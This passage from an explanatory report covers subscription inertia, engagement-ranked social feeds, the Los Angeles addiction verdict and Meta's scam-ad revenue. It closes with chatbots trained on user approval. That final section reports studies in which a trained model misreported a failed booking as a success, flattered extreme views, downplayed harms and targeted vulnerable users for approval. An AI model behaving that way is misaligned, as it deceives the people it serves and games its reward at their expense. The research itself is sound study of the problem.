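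Suppose people want a $10-a-month service for ten months on average, then take another five months to notice that they are still paying. The seller collects an average of $150 from each subscriber instead of $100. If new customers join at a steady rate, about one subscriber in fifteen leaves in an ordinary month, but a third of subscribers at any time no longer want the service. If all of them leave when their card is replaced, a researcher who saw that third leave could infer that inertia had raised revenue by 50 percent.

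Einav and colleagues used a more detailed model of the same kind. They found that cancellations rose sharply when cards were replaced, and estimated that inertia raised sellers' revenue by 14 percent to more than 200 percent, depending on the service. These estimates may be somewhat high, since a few people who still wanted the service may not have bothered to enter a new card number. The baseline is also what sellers would earn if subscribers never forgot, which no law could achieve.

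### The case for automatic renewal

Customers often want automatic renewal. Few people want their phone service or home insurance to stop because they missed an email, and approving every payment for a dozen subscriptions would be a nuisance. Subscribers who pay attention may also get a lower price because others forget to cancel, as alert hotel guests do in Gabaix and Laibson's model.

A ban would therefore hurt many satisfied customers, but sellers could help forgetful ones without a ban. A company that runs a digital service can see which customers have stopped using it. Amazon bases refunds on how many Prime benefits each customer used, and it could use the same records to pause inactive members' payments or ask them whether they want to stay. Few sellers have a reason to do this voluntarily, because the members who would leave are still paying and cost almost nothing to serve.

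US regulators have concentrated on making cancellation easier. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule, which would have required most sellers to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025, days before its main parts were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. In December 2025 the FTC invited comments on a petition for a new rule. Without one, it has to sue companies individually under ROSCA, as it did with Amazon.

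Simple cancellation would help people who abandon a process like Iliad halfway through. It would do much less for the gym members who put off cancelling for two months, or for subscribers who remember a service only when their card expires.

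## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and X are free to join and make their money by showing advertisements, some of them fraudulent, so they earn more the longer people stay. They therefore rank posts by expected engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, replies, time spent or return visits. It is hard to tell from these measures when someone is wasting time, because the people who use a platform most may also be the ones who regret it.

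### How a feed chooses its posts

X, formerly Twitter, published the weights behind its default "For You" feed in August 2026, as Slashdot reported. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the code. When a user opens the feed, X's system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. An AI model then makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, copy its link or report it, and how many seconds they will look at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results to score the post. After some adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling the feed, it shows the user 35 of the highest-scoring posts.

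Suppose a user follows an astronomer and a political commentator. The astronomer has posted an explanation of a new photograph of Saturn, and the commentator has posted an insult to people who vote as the user does. The weights in this table are X's, but the predictions are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Astronomer's post | Commentator's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% chance, adds 0.15 | 4% chance, adds 0.02 |
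| Reply | 5 | 2% chance, adds 0.10 | 8% chance, adds 0.40 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% chance, adds 0.04 | 0.2% chance, adds 0.04 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 15 seconds, adds 0.06 | 15 seconds, adds 0.06 |
| Score | | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The feed puts the commentator's post first because the user is four times as likely to reply to it. The next morning, the user might well wish they had read about Saturn instead of arguing with strangers, but angry and grateful replies raise the score equally.

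X does take dislike into account to some extent. The weight on a predicted report is −234, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would report the commentator's post would lower its score to 0.29 and put Saturn first. But people rarely report a post just because it drew them into an argument.

Twitter gave replies even more weight in 2023, when a predicted reply counted 54 times as much as a predicted like, according to figures discussed by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A predicted reply now counts ten times as much as a predicted like, or forty times as much if the user and the author follow each other. The 2023 formula appeared to ignore whether a user would pause over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute approved of this because ranking by passive attention promotes content that people "can't help rubbernecking". X now counts viewing time, but 15 seconds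 of it adds only 0.06 to a post's score.

### When longer visits make people worse off

A platform might rank posts by engagement in good faith, assuming that people use what they like. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines this assumption by modelling a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have eaten them while hoping someone would take them away.

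In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has two selves. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the feed, and enjoys the posts until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. Whenever a post appeals to it, the user scrolls on to the next one, regardless of what the thoughtful self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones. Tabarrok, who has some sympathy for impulsive behavior, might not accept this.

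Suppose each post is worth 2 to the thoughtful self until that self has had enough, and 0 afterwards, while the time spent on a post is always worth 1. On average, the thoughtful self has had enough after ten posts. If the impulsive self never interferes, the user gains 1 from each post, or 10 in all. The platform can lengthen the average visit to 14 posts by finding posts that stay interesting for longer or posts that are harder to stop scrolling through.

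| Feed | Posts the user wants | Extra posts seen on impulse | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Harder to stop | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |

The two new feeds would score the same in an A/B test that measured visit length, although one helps the user and the other does harm.

In general, write *v* for the average value of a post, *W* for the value of the time it takes, *q* for the chance after each post that the thoughtful self wants another, and *p* for the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Then

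length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Raising either *q* or *p* lengthens the visit. Raising *p* always reduces the benefit, but raising *q* increases it as long as posts are worth more than the time they take. In the last row of the table, *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.8.

If the platform keeps raising *p*, visits get longer until impulsive scrolling cancels the whole benefit, at 20 posts in this example. Beyond that point, the user's thoughtful self foresees that opening the feed will leave it worse off, so the user quits altogether. A platform that measured only visit length would see steady improvement until people left. Naive users would keep coming back even though it leaves them worse off.

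Engagement therefore reflects both selves, and it is sometimes a good guide to what benefits users. Posts that are hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, and in another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, engagement and benefit rise together at first and then diverge. But a platform cannot tell from use alone which self it is serving. A company that judges its chatbot by how long people talk to it has the same problem.

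### What users say they want

Platforms can get more information by asking people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

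The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets typically varied), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Even so, participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. The exception was political tweets, where they preferred the recent ones by 0.18.

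By its users' own account, Twitter was serving them badly on politics but slightly well overall, a milder result than critics of engagement ranking might expect. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, but for political tweets that extra time was a poor sign of what they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also selected the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see from the same twenty or so. These were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they left out tweets from the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed that gave people what they asked for might therefore make political debate more one-sided, though a platform would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026),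 a later study of young adults, found that the news feeds participants arranged for themselves had about as many posts from the opposing political side. These feeds were also less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were.

Finding out what people want takes some effort. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted and built feeds from the answers. Participants preferred these feeds 48 percent of the time and a baseline feed 29 percent of the time. Other participants specified what they wanted through a structured manual process and showed no clear preference for the resulting feeds.

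Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared the posts in 715 X users' feeds with each user's answers to a questionnaire about values. X's ranking was more likely to promote posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people often engage with a post because it makes them angry, and X's ranking treats this as a sign that they want more. Some of the mismatch may instead come from including posts by strangers. People tend to follow accounts that share their values, so a feed that adds posts from other accounts will probably clash with those values more often, however it ranks them.

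### Experiments that changed the feed

These comparisons cannot establish how a ranking affects people over time. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased people's engagement and moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off ranking on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects. A change of opinion does not in itself harm the user, but few people use X in order to have their political opinions changed.

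In an eight-week experiment around the 2024 US election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds that researchers had built on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X (Northwestern University, 2026). The feed that ranked posts by engagement increased moral outrage and political content, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. More varied feeds reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making Bluesky less enjoyable.

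A company may still resist such a change if it expects people to use the product less. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this expectation on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They recruited 9,386 people, left some with their normal feeds, and gave the rest one of five alternatives for up to six months. One alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up the feed, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, people with the new feeds spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Their hostility towards the other political party fell slightly.

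These changes in use are tiny, so the fear of losing customers looks exaggerated, at least for feeds like these. But participants with the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms and no improvement in well-being. The browser extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

### Leaving alone

If feeds make people worse off, people should feel better when they leave. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment to test this. Academics and Meta researchers ran it together before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and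 the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

People who left Facebook for the full six weeks felt a little happier, less depressed and less anxious than the others. The improvement was 0.06 standard deviations, less than a quarter of what an average psychological intervention achieves. For Instagram it was 0.04, which was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Reason (2025) criticised a post on X for publicising the Instagram figure without mentioning this.

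The small effect does not mean that scrolling is nearly harmless, because the experiment mainly compared Instagram and Facebook with other phone apps. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. Two of the same economists had helped run an earlier experiment on leaving Facebook, published in 2020 and the largest up to that point. It relied on people's own accounts of how they used the time, which did not make the switch to other apps clear.

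Asking whether people want to use their phones less is a more direct test of self-control. In an experiment Allcott and colleagues published in 2022, people substantially reduced their social media use when they could set limits on it in advance. People's willingness to pay for the phone-locking app is the same kind of evidence.

### Leaving together

Someone who quits a platform while their friends stay also misses what those friends do there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) separated this loss from the value of the platform itself. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok or Instagram and gave them a financial incentive to answer honestly.

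Researchers first asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform they used for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it. TikTok users wanted $59 on average, and Instagram users wanted $47. By the usual reasoning, these amounts mean that the platforms were worth a lot to their users.

The researchers then offered to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the student answering. Now TikTok users would *pay* $28 on average for this, and Instagram users $10. The students knew that the deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the university's students, and those asked about Instagram estimated the chance of this at around 45 percent.

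The two answers are consistent. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a world in which everyone uses it, themselves included, is worth −$28. Being the only one to leave would be $59 worse than that, or −$87. So the average user stays because leaving alone would be worse, even though they would prefer that the app did not exist. Students without a TikTok account would pay even more than users to get the others off it, an average of $67.

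In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, use is poor evidence of benefit because people stay when an impulse overrides their better judgement. But Bursztyn and colleagues' students could have perfect self-control and foresee everything, and still use a product that makes them worse off. Their use shows only that being on TikTok is better for them than being off it while everyone else is on. Whether TikTok benefits them depends on how this compares with nobody having TikTok, which no student can choose alone. Neither the phone lock nor better information would help these students.

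When Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about map apps, people did not want to get rid of them, which suggests that the students were not simply enjoying the idea of switching off a technology company. The students' most common reason for still using TikTok or Instagram was fear of missing out. They may have overestimated how much they would miss, and college students are probably more sensitive to this than most adults. About a third of TikTok users and half of Instagram users did not prefer a world without the platform. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same overall conclusion.

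A company in this position can gain customers by making its product better or by making life worse for people without it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple, whose iPhones show messages from other brands of phone in green bubbles. Teenagers who dread the green bubble have a reason to buy an iPhone that is unrelated to how well it works. An A/B test that counted new customers would not separate the two strategies.

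The collective trap also limits how far the deactivation experiment generalizes, because Allcott and colleagues measured the effect of individuals leaving while their friends stayed. If a whole school left Instagram, the effect on its pupils' mood could be quite different.

### The Los Angeles trial

In March 2026 a jury had to decide whether the design of YouTube and Instagram had harmed a 20-year-old plaintiff, known in court papers as K.G.M. and in the press as Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to *Judge Rejects Meta, YouTube Bid for New Trial in Youth Harm Case* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026), and said that their attention-grabbing design had addicted her and caused depression and anxiety.

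After seven weeks of testimony, the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that it awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70 percent. One juror said, "We wanted them to feel it." The plaintiff's lawyers say in The Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* that the jurors also found malice, oppression and fraud. Engagement ranking alone would not support such a strong conclusion about intent, since Kleinberg and colleagues' well-meaning platform could have built a similar feed.

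Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. The deactivation experiment gives Meta some support, because the average effects were small. But all its participants were adults, and their six weeks away from Instagram reveal little about the effects of using it from the age of nine. A small average effect can also hide severe harm to a few people.

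The companies asked for a new trial, citing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). According to Shopifreaks' *Meta and Google lose their bid for a new trial* (2026), she reasoned that the claims concerned design choices, such as deliberately stimulating features, and that the court had told jurors not to consider the content.

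Meta responded, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, that this theory also evades the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A feature holds people's attention only if there is something worth looking at, so a company that fears such lawsuits might bury lawful posts because people find them absorbing. The judge's distinction between design and content answers this fairly well for a feature that works the same way whatever it displays, such as autoplay. It is less convincing for ranking, because a system that puts the commentator above the astronomer determines what the user will read first, as a newspaper editor does when choosing the front page.

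A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. That case was about whom children could meet on the platforms, so it is weak evidence about engagement ranking.

The $6 million award is too small to make Meta redesign Instagram, but more than 3,300 similar suits are pending in California. If each ended with the same award, which is unlikely, the total would be about $20 billion. In July, ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported that Meta had appealed, and within a week ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube had too.

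## Fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, chooses advertisements much as X chooses posts, by predicting how each person will respond. Some of these advertisements promote fake investments, shops that never deliver or tickets to concerts that are not happening. The harm is easier to establish than with an absorbing feed, because nobody would knowingly pay for a fake ticket and the scammers clearly intend the harm. Meta's role is harder to judge, because it does not run the scams and says it fights them, but it earns money from showing the advertisements.

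### How the auction works

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. This happens billions of times a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The highest bidder does not always win. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the formula as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

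The estimated action rate is the chance that a given person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Meta predicts it partly from what the person has engaged with before, as Jon Loomer's *how to win the meta ad auction* explains.

Suppose a garden shop bids $1 per click and a fake investment scheme bids $2, and their ads get the same score for relevance and quality.

| Advertisement | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Value per 1,000 views |
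|---|---|---|---|
| Garden shop | $1 | 2% | $20 |
| Fake investment, before the person clicks on a similar one | $2 | 0.5% | $10 |
| Fake investment, afterwards | $2 | 1.5% | $30 |

Once the person clicks on an investment scam, scam advertisements start to beat the garden shop's in the auction. Meta's staff had noted in internal documents that users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more. The news agency Reuters began reporting on a large set of these documents in November 2025, in articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The people who click are often the ones who find the scam believable, so the auction can concentrate fraud on them without anyone at Meta deciding to target them.

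Scammers can also afford to bid more for ads than honest sellers. A shop that buys a spade for $40 and sells it for $50 can spend at most $10 to find the customer, but a scammer who takes the $50 and sends nothing can spend nearly all of it.

Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the system by placing advertisements that asked people whether they wanted to earn 10 percent a week, which compounds to more than 14,000 percent a year. Meta's software offered him ten AI-generated variations. One replaced his question with a false promise, inviting people to "start earning a steady weekly income with our proven system". The software suggested that he approve all ten so that Meta could test them and spend his money on those that performed best. He declined, but his original version still reached more than 20,000 users and brought dozens of inquiries, including one from a man who had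 been up all night looking for work.

### What Meta's staff estimated

In late 2024, according to Reuters, Meta projected that about 10 percent of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. This figure includes advertisements for illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, so not all of it is fraud. A narrower estimate covered only "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta showed these to users about 15 billion times a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or about $1.30 per thousand views. Meta may therefore earn very little from a scam that costs someone their savings.

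Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it had counted many legitimate advertisements and the true figure was lower, but he declined to give that figure. His objection to the $16 billion estimate is reasonable, but the narrower estimate of $7 billion would still be about 4 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue.

Stone added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* pointed out that Google had removed 415 million in 2024. Neither removal count shows how many scams got through, and Platformer notes that no platform publishes that figure.

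### An advertiser who is probably a fraud

Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95 percent. It charged higher prices to suspicious advertisers below that threshold, which it called "penalty bids".

Consider 100 advertisers whom the systems judge 80 percent likely to be fraudulent. If the estimates are accurate, 80 of them are frauds and 20 are honest, and Meta bans none of them. Banning them all would stop 80 frauds at the cost of 20 honest businesses. Write *p* for the probability of fraud, *H* for the harm that a fraudulent advertiser would go on to do, and *L* for the harm of banning an honest one. A ban does more good than harm if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, if

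*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

If an advertiser is 80 percent likely to be a fraud, Meta should keep it only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is more than four times as bad as letting a fraud continue. A threshold of 95 percent implies that a wrongful ban is nineteen times as bad. That ratio is hard to justify if the victims' losses count in full. It is easier to understand if Meta was thinking of its own revenue, since it loses a banned advertiser's spending whether or not the advertiser is honest.

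Meta had some reason to be cautious about bans. A small business that finds all its customers on Instagram could fail after a mistaken ban, and the software's 80 percent rating may overstate the chance that an advertiser is a fraud. But Meta could have suspended these advertisers until they proved who they were. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 each, or $2,000 for all 100. Some frauds would still get through with forged documents.

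Penalty bids reduce the harm at little cost to Meta. Suppose Meta raises a suspect's price from $20 to $30 per thousand views. If the advertiser then buys 40 percent fewer views, its spending falls by 10 percent. If it buys 20 percent fewer, Meta earns 20 percent more from it than before. Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and overall advertising revenue dropped slightly, so the policy did not seem to be a way of making money. But a higher price first drives out advertisers with thin margins, which may well include the 20 honest businesses, while the scams that take the most from each victim can still afford to advertise.

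Meta also tolerated more violations from large customers. A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 without being blocked. Meta found that over half the advertisements from one of its 200 largest customers, Beijing Tengze Technology, broke its rules on deceptive practices, and it responded by charging the company higher prices. Meta said it later stopped doing business with the company, whose registered address did not exist.

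### What enforcement would cost

Reuters reported that in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue. That was about $135 million over six months, including any revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that it thought carried a higher legal risk. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

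Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and staff wrote that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was the company's policy. Meta did plan to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods, from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

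Meta could probably have moved faster against fraudulent advertising. In 2024 about 19 percent of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team after a "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), according to one document. By mid-2025 the share had risen to 16 percent. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

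Meta's staff also knew that checking every advertiser's identity would reduce scams. They estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could lose up to 4.8 percent of its revenue by excluding advertisers. Meta chose to check every advertiser only where the law required it. In Taiwan, regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, and the company complied.

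Taiwan's government says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96 percent. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found an immediate drop in scam advertisements of up to 29 percent. The 96 percent figure covers a longer period, during which the government also introduced other measures, such as its own AI system for scanning advertisements. But Meta's auction redirected many of the blocked advertisements to users in other countries, so Taiwan's law protected its residents partly by exposing other people to more scams.

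Japan was considering a similar law. Meta knew that Japanese regulators were checking for scams in its public ad library. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams there, ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. This removed some scams, but it also made the problem look smaller to regulators than it was. Japan did not require verification.

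### Lawsuits and regulators

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles. The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026, according to KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* (2026), and Santa Clara County sued in May on behalf of everyone in California, according to The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that in October Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case.

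Rhode Island alleges that Meta helped to create fraudulent advertisements and knowingly used account data to help scammers reach vulnerable people, according to the Attorney General's Office's summary of the complaint, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. The variations that Meta's software offered Horwitz support the first allegation. The second is harder to prove, because the auction would direct the advertisements to those people even if nobody at Meta intended it. Meta calls the lawsuit unfounded.

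Victims have had less success in federal court. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that in another case, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content. That argument is fair for scams that nobody could have spotted, but Meta also showed advertisements from people its own systems had identified as likely scammers.

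In September a German court held Meta liable for fake investment advertisements that used a financial website's brand and its founder's image, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026). On 3 December the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which sets out the duties of online platforms in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had failed to properly assess the risk of scam advertisements or to detect fake accounts that posted them in bulk. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to an Associated Press story relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

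If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Based on 2024 revenue, the maximum would be almost $10 billion, more than Meta earned from "higher risk" scam advertisements in a year. Meta also agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to settle most US states' claims that it had designed its platforms to addict children. Meta's staff assumed that penalties would cost less than enforcement, but that now looks doubtful.

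Meta has also changed its policy. Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 percent, and that the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Even at early 2025 rates, a tenth of Meta's revenue would be about $18 billion a year, so the policy's effect depends heavily on whether Meta can recognise scammers posing as low-risk businesses.

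### A model of products that look better than they are

A platform that can predict which scam will attract a user knows something that the user does not. Acemoglu and colleagues studied this kind of advantage in their model of "glossy" products, which are bad but temporarily seem good. In the model, a product is worth 1 to the user if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Good products never disappoint the user. Ordinary bad products eventually do, but glossy ones cannot until the gloss has worn off.

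The platform knows which products start out glossy, while the user knows only that some do. The user reasons correctly from experience but infers nothing from which products the platform offers. The platform charges the most the user will pay, which equals the user's estimate of the probability that the product is good.

Suppose the user thinks that half of all products are good and that half of the bad ones are glossy. Out of four products, the user would expect two good ones, one ordinary bad one and one glossy bad one.

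| What the platform offers at first | Price | Average worth | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product picked without knowing which are glossy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A product it knows is not glossy | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| A product it knows is glossy | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The platform's knowledge can therefore help or harm the user, depending on which product earns the platform more. A product without gloss has a one-in-three chance of being bad, in which case the user will find out and stop paying for it. A glossy product is certainly bad, but the platform can safely sell it until the gloss wears off. As the user becomes more confident, the platform can raise the price. If the gloss never wore off, the price of the worthless product would climb towards 0.67.

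On average, users lose if the gloss wears off more slowly than one threshold rate and gain if it wears off faster than another. Both thresholds depend on how fast ordinary bad products disappoint, how many bad products are glossy, and how much the user and the platform care about the future. Acemoglu and colleagues do not establish whether users gain or lose between the two.

In the example, a larger range of products also makes things worse, because it is more likely to include a glossy one. Each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, so the chance that a platform has at least one glossy product rises from 25 percent with one product to 76 percent with five and 94 percent with ten. The conclusion that a larger range is worse assumes that the gloss lasts and that users begin with little idea of which products are good.

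The model fits the Meta case in several ways. Someone who sees an advertisement for a fake investment may not realise they are seeing it because of something they clicked on earlier. Many scams also keep their gloss for a long time. For example, a fake concert ticket can look genuine until the night of the concert. And the more scammers advertise, the more likely the auction is to match a particular person with a scam that appeals to them.

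But in the model, the platform sells the product itself and earns nothing more from it once the user discovers the truth. On Meta, the advertiser has already paid by the time the victim discovers the scam, and the victim may blame only the scammer, who can open a new account. Meta therefore has less reason to worry about users discovering scams than the model suggests. The model also leaves out fines and rival platforms, and it assumes the platform knows which glossy products are bad, whereas Meta often had only an estimate of how likely an advertiser was to be fraudulent. It cannot explain why Meta set its threshold at 95 percent or why Meta verified advertisers in Taiwan before doing so in most other countries. The staff's calculations about revenue and fines explain those decisions better.

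## Chatbots and companion apps rewarded for approval and continued use

A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, while Meta's auction can only choose among existing advertisements. The chatbot's developer can train it to write the kinds of replies people reward. If the reward is a good rating or a longer conversation, the chatbot can get it by helping people, but also by flattering them or making it awkward for them to leave.

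### How a rating becomes a training signal

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how these clicks can affect later versions. A new model learns first from a large body of text and then from examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the developer's system scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

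Developers have usually paid people to rate replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that customers rate them for free. Training on customers' ratings also helps a company's business, because satisfied people use the product more.

A rating only records what someone thinks of a reply at the time. A person who shows a chatbot a bad business plan may give its praise a thumbs-up and lose their savings a year later, but the rating will still count in favour of that reply.

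Suppose the main reward signal, which measures accuracy and usefulness, gives honest criticism of the plan 0.8 and empty praise 0.6. Users' ratings average 0.5 for the criticism and 0.9 for the praise. If the ratings have weight *w* in the total score and the main signal has the rest, then

score for criticism = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

score for praise = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

Praising a bad plan scores higher than criticising it once *w*, the weight on ratings, is more than a third. A developer who raised that weight from 30 to 40 percent would therefore train the model to praise bad plans instead of criticising them.

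### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested, in four settings, what happens when a developer trains a model only on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other AI models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they retrained the model to write more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones.

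| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, talks to a chatbot therapist | Encouragement | Encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails where the user cannot see it | Not hearing about an error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
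| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it and enjoyed it | Play down the risks so that more users try it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the political setting, the model was fairly sycophantic from the start and became more so.

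Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users and a small minority who liked bad advice. Even when the minority was 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This kind of targeting can get a model more approval. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sensible advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sensible advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets 2, but a model that can tell the users apart gets all 100. A slot machine maker faces a trade-off, because a feature that makes problem gamblers spend more may put off other players. A chatbot can avoid this trade-off by treating each user differently.

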